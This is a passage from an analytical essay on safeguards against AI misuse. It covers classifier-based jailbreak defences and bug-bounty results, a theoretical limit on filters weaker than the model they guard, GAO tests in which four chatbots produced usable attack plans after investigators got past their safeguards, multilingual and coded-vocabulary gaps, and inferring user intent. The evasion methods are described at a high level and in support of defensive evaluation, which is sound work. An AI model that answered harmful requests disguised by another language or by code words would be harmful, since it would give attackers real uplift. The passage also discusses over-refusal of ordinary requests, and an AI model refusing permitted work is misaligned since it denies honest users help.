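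The participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. Sharma and colleagues think the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than the filter, much as the boat program exploited its score.

This prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which would be 4.4 million requests a day in the example above. The test showed that a filter could hold out for two months, but this one was far too strict to sell.

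Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons and tested it on thousands of machine-generated jailbreak attempts. Claude blocked 14 per cent of them on its own and more than 95 per cent with the classifiers. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent. They also raised the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, notes that this rise was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so students and chemists with good reasons to ask were affected more than the average suggests.

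Machine-generated attempts don't adapt to a filter the way determined people do. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a similar system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with it. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

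Anthropic gives two reasons why the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, although it would normally fix weaknesses as it found them. But a real attacker could keep trying for longer than a week.

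Cunningham and colleagues improved the system in three steps. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a tester found a method that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

| System | Computing cost (earlier classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
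| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the final system, a probe monitors every conversation and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a text classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. With 10 million requests a day, about 550,000 would get the second check and about 5,000 would be refused. The refusal rate comes from a December 2025 trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which Anthropic ran in "shadow" mode, where a filter scores real requests without affecting the answers. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1 per cent to the computing used by Claude Opus 4.

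The company advertises an 87 per cent fall in the refusal rate, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. But in later tests the older design's rate was only 0.073 per cent, and the final system refuses slightly more than the previous one. The fall in cost is the clearer improvement, and it matters for safety because a company is more likely to keep a cheap filter on for everyone.

The evidence that the final system is harder to get past is promising but limited. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. With only one discovery, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide. The true rate of discovery could be more than five times the measured rate, which would be higher than the rate measured for the oldest system in the table. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude, and the questions and rewards changed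 between some of the tests.

Paid testers can also miss jailbreaks that specialists find. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues say that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and substantial effort. The programme's participants had found none that met the standard.

Getting past a filter can make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two methods of doing so on Claude Opus 4 and measured its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The score fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one method and to 49 per cent with the other. The size of the difference between the two methods concerned them because it suggests that attackers could find others that preserve more of the model's ability.

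### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Anthropic's filters are smaller and cheaper than the models they protect, as most filters have to be. A filter as capable as the model could double the cost of every answer, and someone would have to make sure that the filter itself was trustworthy. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference in computing power can leave gaps that no weaker filter can close.

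Their main theorem concerns a filter on requests. Its developers can test the model as often as they like, but they can't give the filter full access to the model's internals. The filter must also let through a varied supply of harmless requests, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything. Ball and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, there is a model and a source of harmful requests for which any filter that runs significantly faster than the model can do hardly better than guess which requests are harmful.

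The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but cannot be solved without a long, fixed amount of computing. Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed one in 1996. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe that such puzzles work, but nobody has proved it. The assumption gives a precise meaning to the idea that a model can have time to work something out when its filter does not.

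Ball and colleagues also prove, under the same assumption, that for some models and standards of harm no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. This result is relevant where harm is hard to judge from the answer, as in their example of a complicated business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain customers. It is less relevant to an answer that anyone with the right training would recognise as dangerous.

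They conclude that developers can't make a model safe using only filters outside it. A probe is a partial exception, because it reads the model's internal activity and so reuses the model's own computation. The theorem about requests therefore doesn't directly rule out a good probe, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

The theorems also bear on Bengio's proposal to use a non-agentic "Scientist AI" as a guardrail for an untrusted agent. Ball and colleagues say that a Scientist AI with less computing power than the agent can't reliably block every harmful request. If it is just as capable and trustworthy, they see no reason to use the untrusted agent. They add that the only way to find out how harmful an action is may sometimes be to carry it out, and a Scientist AI would not do that.

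The first part of this criticism is stronger than the second. Bengio and his co-authors accept that a guardrail has to be as intelligent as the system it oversees, so a cheap Scientist AI would not be enough. But they designed the Scientist AI not to act, so a company that wants software to book flights or change files would still need an agent, even if the guardrail were equally intelligent.

The theorem about requests proves only that there is a model that weaker filters can't guard, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The proof also doesn't show how often a filter will miss the requests that people actually send, which Anthropic's tests are meant to measure. A filter that misses one malicious request in 100 can't guarantee that misuse is blocked, but it could still prevent most of it.

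Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network by exploiting a type of flaw that people had considered theoretical. That is a good reason not to base a safety plan on a filter that nobody has broken yet.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

In spring 2026, staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, got past the safeguards on four leading chatbots without using advanced mathematics. They tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. According to MeriTalk (2026), they randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a bombing with mass casualties and two to a scenario about an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm.

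GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, reports that each of the four platforms produced usable information for an attack in less than 12 hours. The requests triggered safeguards on every platform, but the investigators got past these safeguards with techniques that were already common. GAO did not publish its prompts or methods, or say which platform produced which plan.

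Some safeguards may have come too late. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account after testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. A user could have copied the information before it disappeared.

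GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews, and called them largely viable. The plans contained mistakes, including a date that did not match any scheduled event, inaccurate maps and physical barriers missing from the chatbots' answers. For safety reasons, the investigators did not test every instruction. They assessed whether the information would help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed.

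FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports Anthropic's objection that GAO's tests could not measure uplift because they had no comparison group. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the platforms combined it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. According to IBTimes UK, GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful and replied that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. Anthropic has the better argument on this point, because without a second group of investigators using only a search engine, the claim about weeks or months is an informed guess.

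Anthropic also said that GAO ran too few trials for statistical significance, ran them at one point in time, and could not compare the platforms with each other. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with all of this. The main finding still holds, because four successes in four tests show that an outsider could get past the safeguards. But four tests are too few to show how often a less persistent or less skilled person would succeed.

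OpenAI argued that the report did not always separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. The investigators had assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. GAO replied that its description of its methods gave further detail and that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

OpenAI also reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three fell short of its policies. That is just under 1 per cent, close to the miss rate in the example of repeated attempts. This helps explain why OpenAI and GAO described the same tests so differently, since OpenAI could point to hundreds of acceptable responses and GAO needed only a few bad ones. However, the count of three is OpenAI's own, and responses that were acceptable individually may also have contributed to the plan.

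GAO's Kevin Walsh described a similar result for more than 300 prompts that he had discussed with one of the companies. By that company's count, about a third led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to suggestions of something less harmful. Walsh agreed that these results were almost a showcase for the safeguards, but said his team still "got the nefarious information that we were after".

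All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI told ABC News that GAO had used an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). OpenAI sent the same requests to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which refused the prompts behind the three bad responses, but GAO did not check this independently. A real attacker would also change tactics after a refusal, which OpenAI's replay did not test. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it treats paid accounts in the United States, like the ones GAO used, as less risky than free or foreign ones. That policy may be sensible on average, but an attacker could easily seem less risky by using a paid US account.

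GAO's results are compatible with Anthropic's tests of its classifiers, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither of GAO's scenarios involved those weapons. GAO also tested whole products, including trained refusals and account checks, and did not say which safeguard had failed in each case.

GAO's secrecy about its methods protects the public but makes the failures harder to study and fix. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked GAO for any further detail it could share so that the company could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards.

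## Other languages and coded vocabulary

A content filter classifies the words it receives, but people can express the same meaning in other words. They can write in a language that the filter's developers had few examples of, or give an ordinary word a meaning that only their own group knows. Developers can expect to improve a filter for a language such as Swahili by collecting more text in it, because the language is public and changes slowly. Old examples of a private code may not help, however, because the code can change as soon as outsiders learn it.

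### Why skill crosses languages further than refusal does

A language model gets most of its abilities from predicting text in many languages. Sentences with the same meaning in different languages produce similar activations inside the model, so a pharmacy assistant that learned about medicines mainly from English text can also answer questions about them in Swahili. The model learns to refuse requests in a later and much smaller stage of training, mostly in English.

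In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a large and growing gap between the amount of safety research on English and on other languages, including widely used ones. They also report that training a model to avoid toxic language tends to carry over from one language to others, while training it to refuse harmful requests does not.

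A low-resource language is one with little text available for training and testing models, however many people speak it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, class a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1 per cent of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and as high-resource if it makes up more than 1 per cent. They gave three open-weight models harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 per cent of the harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9 per cent in the middle group and 43.9 per cent in low-resource languages. The models differed widely in low-resource languages, where Gemma 2 refused 70.3 per cent of harmful requests and Qwen2.5 refused 28.8 per cent.

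A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. To find out which, Aziz and colleagues took the difference between the models' average activations for harmful and harmless requests in high-resource languages and used it to score every request for harmfulness, much as Anthropic's probes do. In low-resource languages, harmful requests still tended to score higher than harmless ones, but they scored lower than in English, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse.

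Suppose the pharmacy assistant refuses any request that scores above 5. In English, a question about how to poison a relative scores 8 and a question about opening hours scores 1. In Amharic, the same questions score 4 and 0.5, so the assistant answers the poisoning question even though it scores eight times as high as the other. Lowering the Amharic threshold to 2 would fix this without teaching the model anything new about poison.

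Aziz and colleagues tried such a remedy. They trained a small classifier on high-resource languages, adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language, and used it to strengthen or weaken the model's own signal of harm. The refusal rate was then 54.5 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, compared with about 34 points for the unaltered models. The method needs few examples in each low-resource language, but the models still fail to refuse many harmful requests.

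In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) see a more basic problem. The harmless requests in the earlier experiment looked nothing like the harmful ones, so the score might reflect wording more than harm. The pharmacy needs to distinguish the poisoner from a parent who asks whether two tablets are an overdose for a toddler. If the parent's question scores 3.7 in Amharic and the poisoner's scores 4, no threshold will work well.

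They trained a probe on English and tested it on two models in nine other languages. The tests compared harmful requests first with unrelated harmless ones, then with harmless ones that sound harmful. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Languages (average) | Unrelated harmless requests | Harmless requests that sound harmful |
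|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French, Spanish, Mandarin | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Hindi, Vietnamese, Arabic | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Telugu, Swahili, Amharic | 0.989 | 0.713 |

Amharic alone scored 0.561 on the harder test. The second model, Aya Expanse, showed the same pattern.

The way models split text into tokens may be part of the explanation. For each word of the English version, Qwen2.5 needs about one token in Mandarin but about eight in Telugu, which could leave little of a sentence's meaning in each token. Hindi doesn't fit this explanation well, because the model also splits it into many tokens but loses much less accuracy. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda could not separate the effect of tokenization from that of scarce training text.

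Their result also depends on machine translation. They translated the test requests with a fairly small program, then checked the translations by turning them back into English and measuring how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese matched about equally well, yet accuracy fell much further in Telugu, so poor translation is unlikely to explain the whole drop. But a translation can match most of the original and still lose the one word that made a request harmful. They also call the 200 harmful requests "safe" in one place, which looks like a slip but makes the set-up harder to check.

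The two findings are compatible. A model can be able to distinguish a request for help poisoning someone from a question about opening hours, but not from a worried parent's question about poison. Adjusting a threshold would help with the first distinction, but the second probably needs more training in the language.

Safety training in more languages has had mixed results. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that training in high-resource languages reduced harmful answers, while training in low-resource languages brought little or no improvement. *MPO* (2025) found that models' preference for safe answers over unsafe ones, measured by a score used in training, was much weaker in low-resource languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that, in both models it tested, safety training worked better when it included other languages than when it used only high-resource ones. This result is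 more encouraging, but it comes from a different method and newer models, so it doesn't show that the 2024 experiment was wrong.

### How large the gap is

People have known about this weakness since at least the time of GPT-4, when Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* listed switching languages among the ways users had got past filters. The broadest official test came in 2025. The international network of AI safety institutes outlined it in Paris that February in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

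Government testers from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to bypass safeguards. The languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. People who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable. On average, 85.1 per cent were acceptable for one model and 73.7 per cent for the other, and every language was within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result.

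That gap is much smaller than the one Aziz and colleagues found, but the tests measured different things. Several of the ten languages have plenty of text online, and some of the prompts were harmless, so even a model with weak safeguards could answer them acceptably. Results in some areas were also worse than the averages. When prompts tried to override the safeguards, only about half the answers in Japanese, Korean and Swahili were acceptable for at least one model, even though Japanese is not a low-resource language. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

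The newest commercial models differ in which language they fail in most often. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They tested 61 configurations, mostly the same few models at different randomness settings. Failure rates ranged from 2.3 to 28.1 per cent. Twenty-two configurations, including all the Grok and DeepSeek ones, failed most often in English, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

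Zhang and colleagues found that Grok misunderstood the request in only 2.2 per cent of its responses, too few to explain why it was safer in other languages. They don't know the reason. The Grok model gave harmful answers to 22 per cent of English prompts and 12.3 per cent of Bengali ones, so the difference partly reflects weak English safeguards and doesn't show that the Bengali ones are strong.

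Filters also work less well outside English. They often err by missing harmful requests in other languages, according to *SingGuard* (2026). In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, every family of filters got its highest score in English. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a failure outside English comes from the model or the filter. The Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up, recommends testing the two separately.

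Training a filter on the right languages can nearly remove the gap between its performance in English and in other languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a filter for English and ten Indic languages that had an F1 score of 0.891 on English requests and an average of 0.879 on requests in the other languages. F1 combines the share of harmful items a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

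The most recent result covers 17 languages. *HaloGuard 2.0* (November 2026) reports an average F1 of 83.1 out of 100 on the PolyGuardPrompts benchmark, in which about 4,800 of the 29,053 responses are harmful. Extra training cut the number of harmful responses that the filter missed from 1,531 (about 32 per cent) to 360 (7.5 per cent). False alarms fell less, from 1,999 to 1,482, so about a quarter of the filter's flags were still wrong.

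The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the developers generated the extra training examples from the filter's mistakes on the same benchmark. They aimed the training at the kinds of case where the filter had failed, although they did not train it on the benchmark's own prompts and responses. PolyGuardPrompts is also a limited guide to the hardest languages, since all 17 of its languages, even Thai and Hindi, have a fair amount of text online.

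The gap seems to be closing for languages on which developers train and test their filters, but there is no good evidence that it is closing for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum says most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Those 10 to 20 include the languages of a large share of internet users, but a person looking for a weak spot needs only one language that nobody tested. A confident answer would require repeating the same test on successive models in the same languages, which nobody has done.

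The measurements also contain errors. In one set of prompts that researchers often use, Zhang and colleagues found that a translator had turned "hot-wire a car" into the equivalent of "warm a car", so a helpful answer was harmless. In the joint government test, an AI judge disagreed with people on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15.0 per cent of the Telugu ones. Its most common mistake was to accept answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and a company's answer filter could make the same mistake.

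Local circumstances can also change what counts as harmful. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an answer with little risk in one country may help an attacker in another where access to biological materials is poorly controlled. Some of the translated copyright questions in the joint test were harmless in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired. Translating an English test word for word would not reveal either difference.

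### Harmless speech in poorly covered languages

Stricter safeguards for other languages can cause the opposite error, where a system refuses harmless questions or gives weaker answers to them. A parent who asks about a toddler's medicine in Korean might get a vaguer reply than one who asks in English, and would have no way of knowing it.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured whether safeguards make models less helpful in some languages than in others. They compared four models with versions of the same models whose refusal training no longer worked. They asked harmless but sensitive-sounding questions in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and an AI judge chose the more helpful answer from each pair. If the judge preferred the unguarded version more often in Korean than in English, the safeguards reduced helpfulness more in Korean. They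 compared two versions of the same model because a model may write worse Korean with or without safeguards.

The safeguards usually reduced the models' usefulness more in the other languages than in English, and in many cases they also gave less protection. In most of the models, Chinese speakers lost more usefulness than English speakers even where the protection was about as good.

Refusals explained only part of the loss. Both versions often answered, but the guarded one left out practical steps or covered less of the subject. A company that counts only refusals would miss this. However, the judge was a language model and might favour longer answers. The questions were also translated from English rather than asked by Korean or Thai speakers.

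Thai was an exception on Llama 3.3, the only model that officially supports Thai but none of the other four languages. Thai speakers got slightly more protection than English speakers, with slightly more false positives. Qwen3 seemed to produce very few false positives in some languages, but Yoon and colleagues found that its safeguards often failed to activate outside English. A filter that never blocks anything has no false positives, so *BabelSafe* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual filters, highlights low false-positive rates only for filters that catch at least half of the harmful material.

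### Words that mean what a group agrees they mean

In 1775, Paul Revere and the sexton of a Boston church agreed that one lantern in the church tower would mean the British were coming by land and two would mean by sea. The philosopher David Lewis used this story in *Convention* (1969) to explain how signals get their meanings. The opposite arrangement would have worked just as well, as long as both men used it, so better coverage of English would not have helped a filter interpret the lanterns.

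Lewis defines a convention as a regular way of behaving that solves a coordination problem. People follow it because they expect others to, and they would have been just as happy with a different one if everyone else had followed it. Word meanings work like this. English speakers call a folding rain cover an "umbrella" because other English speakers do, and nothing about the word's sound requires it.

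The number of possible codes grows very quickly with the number of signals. Two signals can be matched to two meanings in two ways, but five signals can be matched to five meanings in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. A small group can agree in one message that "umbrella" will mean a forged prescription. A filter that learns from labelled examples can detect this use only after someone has noticed it and the developers have collected enough cases to retrain the filter. If that takes six weeks and the group changes its words every month, the group will have replaced each word before the filter can detect it.

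Changing a code also takes effort from the group, because every member has to learn the new meaning and expect the others to know it. This is easy for five friends but hard for a movement that wants to attract strangers. Moderators can learn any code that newcomers can pick up from public posts.

### What happened when platforms blocked words

Social media companies faced this problem years before chatbot developers did. In 2012 Instagram began blocking searches for some tags that promoted eating disorders and showing warnings on others. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 for *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (2016). Users responded to the restrictions by spelling the tags differently, and the spellings became more elaborate over time. Posts with the altered tags attracted 15 to 30 per cent more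 participation and support, and the associated material was more extreme, with more references to self-harm.

The study by Chancellor and colleagues shows that blocking the original words failed to end the conversations. It does not prove that the restrictions made anyone worse, because the people who adopted new spellings may have been the most committed from the start, and the researchers had no similar unrestricted community for comparison.

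Altered spellings are easier to catch than ordinary words with a second meaning, because a program can look for words that closely resemble a blocked one. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023), Julia Mendelsohn and colleagues studied dog whistles, expressions that sound innocent to most people but have a second, often hateful meaning for a few. The speaker can deny the second meaning if anyone objects. They compiled a glossary of more than 300 dog whistles and found that hateful sentences got past automated toxicity detectors more easily when a dog whistle replaced the usual name for the group under attack.

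A platform could block every word in the glossary, but most of the messages it blocked would be innocent. If a million messages a month contain the word "umbrella" and 2,000 of them are about forged prescriptions, a ban would block 499 innocent messages for every correct catch. Once the group switched to another word, the ban would block only innocent messages.

The ban would also stop people from warning others about the code, because a teacher, journalist or worried parent has to repeat a coded word to explain it.

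Using coded vocabulary doesn't prove bad intent either. "Algospeak" means words that people alter or invent to keep automated moderation from suppressing their posts. In *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023), Ella Steen and colleagues interviewed 19 TikTok creators. Many of them used algospeak to discuss topics like sexuality because they believed TikTok would otherwise restrict their videos unfairly. Nineteen interviews can't show how common this is, and the creators were guessing how TikTok's software would respond. But a filter that treated every odd spelling as suspicious would penalise the people whom earlier filters had already treated badly.

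### Whether a model that answers has already decoded

Much of this is probably less of a problem for language models than for word lists. A word list cannot detect that "umbrella" means a forged prescription. But if somebody asks a chatbot how to get an umbrella and it tells them where to buy one for the rain, the code has done no harm. The chatbot can give useful help with forgery only if it has identified the question as being about forgery, and in that case it has the information it needs to refuse.

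The reply can be set out in three steps:

1. A harmful answer has to be about the harmful thing.
2. To give one, the model must connect the request with the harmful thing.
3. Whatever the model can connect with the request, it can also judge.

A model that can't follow a request in a foreign language such as Telugu is unlikely to give a dangerous answer in that language. Vij and colleagues found that invented or meaningless text, which is of little use to an attacker, was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili.

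Unlike word lists, models can also use context. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024), Julia Kruk and colleagues had language models separate coded uses of dog whistles from ordinary ones, and collected 16,550 high-confidence examples of coded use. A model with that ability could leave the messages about rain alone. However, when Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 to identify and explain dog whistles, its success varied widely by type of expression and by targeted group. Newer models are much more capable, but their training data won't include a code that a group invented last week.

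The third step is the weakest, because a model that can recognise a harmful request may still answer it. In low-resource languages, the models that Aziz and colleagues tested detected much of the harm but still answered more than half of the harmful requests. Balani and Panda's results also raise the possibility that a model might interpret a request well enough to answer it but not well enough to distinguish it from a harmless one that sounds similar. They did not test the answers, so how often this happens is unknown.

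The reply also assumes that the same system interprets the request and screens it. A separate, weaker filter may let through a request that the model then decodes. Filtering the answer as well helps, because an answer about forging prescriptions may be in plain English even if the question was not. It helps less if the answer is in the same code or in a language that the filter handles badly. A company could translate everything into English first, but the translation might take slang literally and turn a request about stealing a car into one about warming it up.

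Some tasks require no decoding, so the second step fails for them. If someone asks a model to put a phrase into a cheerful slogan, translate it or print it on a poster, the model can do the job well without knowing that the phrase has a second meaning, because the intended readers already know it. Similarly, the sexton could have sent a boy up the tower to hang two lanterns, and Revere would have got the message even if the boy didn't know what it meant.

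## Working out what a user intends

A language model may interpret every word of a request correctly without being able to identify what the person wants the answer for. According to premise 5, nobody can reliably infer a user's purpose from text and account data.

### One action under several descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe describes a man pumping drinking water into the tank of a house. Someone else has put a slow poison in the source. The people in the house lead a great state and are exterminating the Jews, and the poisoner hopes better people will govern once they are dead. The poisoner has explained all this to the man at the pump.

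Anscombe imagines a man pumping poisoned water into a house's tank and asks what he is doing. He is moving his arm up and down, working the pump, filling the tank, and poisoning the household. He is also tightening certain muscles, making the pump click in a rhythm, and casting a face-like shadow on a rockery. On her view, moving his arm and poisoning the household are one action under two descriptions.

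Anscombe asks "Why?" about each description of what a man at a pump is doing, to find out under which descriptions his action is intentional. If someone asks why he is beating out that rhythm, he can say he didn't know he was, so he isn't doing it intentionally. If someone asks why he is moving his arm, he can say he is working the pump. He works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison the household. Each answer gives the purpose of the step before it, a sequence that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* calls "the order of intention".

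Now suppose nobody had told him about the poison. His arm would move in the same way and the same people would die, but he would only be filling a tank. Someone who could see only his arm could not tell whether he knew about the poison. The Soviet scientists who believed their weapons research was basic science were in the position of the man who hadn't been told.

Asking people what they intend may not help either. Anscombe considers a man who knows he is pumping poisoned water but says he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. She asks whether people can determine their intentions just by saying what they are. A chatbot user who gives a reason for a request may simply be lying.

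But Anscombe did not think that purposes were usually hidden. In a passage that Speaks (2004) quotes in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, she criticises the idea that intentions exist only in the mind, and says that what a person does is the first thing to examine, not the last. She also points out that people can usually say what someone nearby is doing, and that this usually reveals what the person intends. Speaks objects that how we find out about intentions need not show what they are. That is a fair criticism of Anscombe's theory, but premise 5 is only about how we find out what someone intends.

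A neighbour who noticed the man at the pump fetching his own water from another well would have good reason to suspect him. A chatbot often has only the equivalent of the arm, a single request without the events before and after it. Three ordinary professional questions have the same problem:

| Question | An honest user's purpose | A malicious user's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A locksmith's: how to open a lock without its key | Letting a tenant back into her flat | Getting into someone else's flat |
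| A pharmacist's: which medicines are dangerous together | Stopping a patient from taking both | Getting a patient to take both |
| A security tester's: how to check a server for a known weakness | Helping the owner repair it | Breaking into the server |

In each row, both people need the same answer. The facts that distinguish them are outside the request, such as the tenant's name on the lease or the tester's contract with the server's owner. The two requests in the phishing example were identical, but people can usually word a request in different ways, and their wording may reveal something about their intent.

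### What the wording can show

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds of malice = prior odds of malice × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the user is malicious before anyone reads the request, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a malicious user would word the request this way, divided by the probability that an honest user would.

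Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of the pharmacy assistant's users is malicious, as in the example about filters. The prior odds of malice are 1 to 99,999. If 2 per cent of malicious users and 0.1 per cent of honest users would use a certain wording, the likelihood ratio is 20. The posterior odds are 20 to 99,999, or about 1 to 5,000. A user who chooses that wording is about 20 times as likely as the average user to be malicious, but is still almost certainly honest.

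The wording would have to be about 100,000 times more likely to come from a malicious user than from an innocent one to make malice as likely as not. A plain statement that the user wants to kill someone might come close, although novelists and people making bad jokes write such things too. Some people do reveal their intent, as the procurement manager in Moscow did when he had Claude write about avoiding trade controls.

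Nobody knows these ratios precisely, because companies can study only the malicious users they catch, who are probably more careless with their wording than those they miss.

### Claims that cost nothing to make

A user can also try to lower the estimated odds of malice by writing "I am a nurse". Suppose 30 per cent of honest people who ask a certain question say this, and 3 per cent of malicious people do. The claim then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. If the rest of the message has a ratio of 20 and the two pieces of evidence are independent within each group, the combined ratio is only 2.

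If the assistant starts answering people who say they are nurses, malicious users have a reason to say it too. Once 30 per cent of them do, the claim's ratio is 1 and it no longer helps the assistant distinguish malicious users from honest ones. If all of them do, the ratio is about 3.3, and a real nurse who mentions her job looks more suspicious than someone who gives no reason. Malicious users can also copy the wording of honest users once they find that the assistant refuses suspicious wording, and the ratio for suspicious wording then falls from 20 towards 1.

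Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it does not directly affect anyone's payoff. Such messages can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company, Rayco, deciding which of two jobs to offer Sally. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. In the first version, she will be happiest in the job that suits her ability, so she has no reason to lie and Rayco can believe her. In the second, she wants the more demanding job whatever her ability, so she would claim high ability either way and Rayco would learn nothing from the claim.

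Some of the pharmacy assistant's users have reason to tell it the truth, and others have reason to mislead it. A parent wants to give a toddler's weight accurately, because a wrong weight could lead to a wrong dose. But a nurse and a poisoner both want the assistant to think they are a nurse, so both may say they are. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) uses the term "pooling equilibrium" for the result when every type of sender sends the same signal and the receiver learns nothing from it.

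Farrell and Rabin also describe a case in between, where Sally wants Rayco to overestimate her ability, but only slightly, because she doesn't want a job she can't do. In that case, vague claims can still carry some information. A first-year nursing student might call herself a nurse to get a fuller answer, but she would be less likely to call herself a toxicologist, because she might not understand the reply.

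A claim is more convincing if it is harder for a dishonest person to make. In the economist Michael Spence's example, which Sobel summarises, able workers get an education partly to show employers that they are able. This works only because education is easier for them than for less able workers. Similarly, a nurse could give a registration number that the pharmacy can check. This kind of check is one of the access controls described in the next section.

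However, providing the proof then burdens honest users. In the standard model that Sobel describes, all but the lowest type of sender would be better off if the receiver already knew the truth, because they would not have to use resources on signals. A registration number also shows only that someone is a nurse, and a nurse who means to poison a patient can get one as easily as her colleagues can.

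The theory probably exaggerates how much people lie. Farrell and Rabin say in a footnote that people seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should. Some malicious users won't think to claim they are a nurse, or won't bother. The claim may therefore be useful evidence of intent when the possible harm is minor, but it is least useful against the determined people companies worry about most.

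### When a refusal is worth its cost

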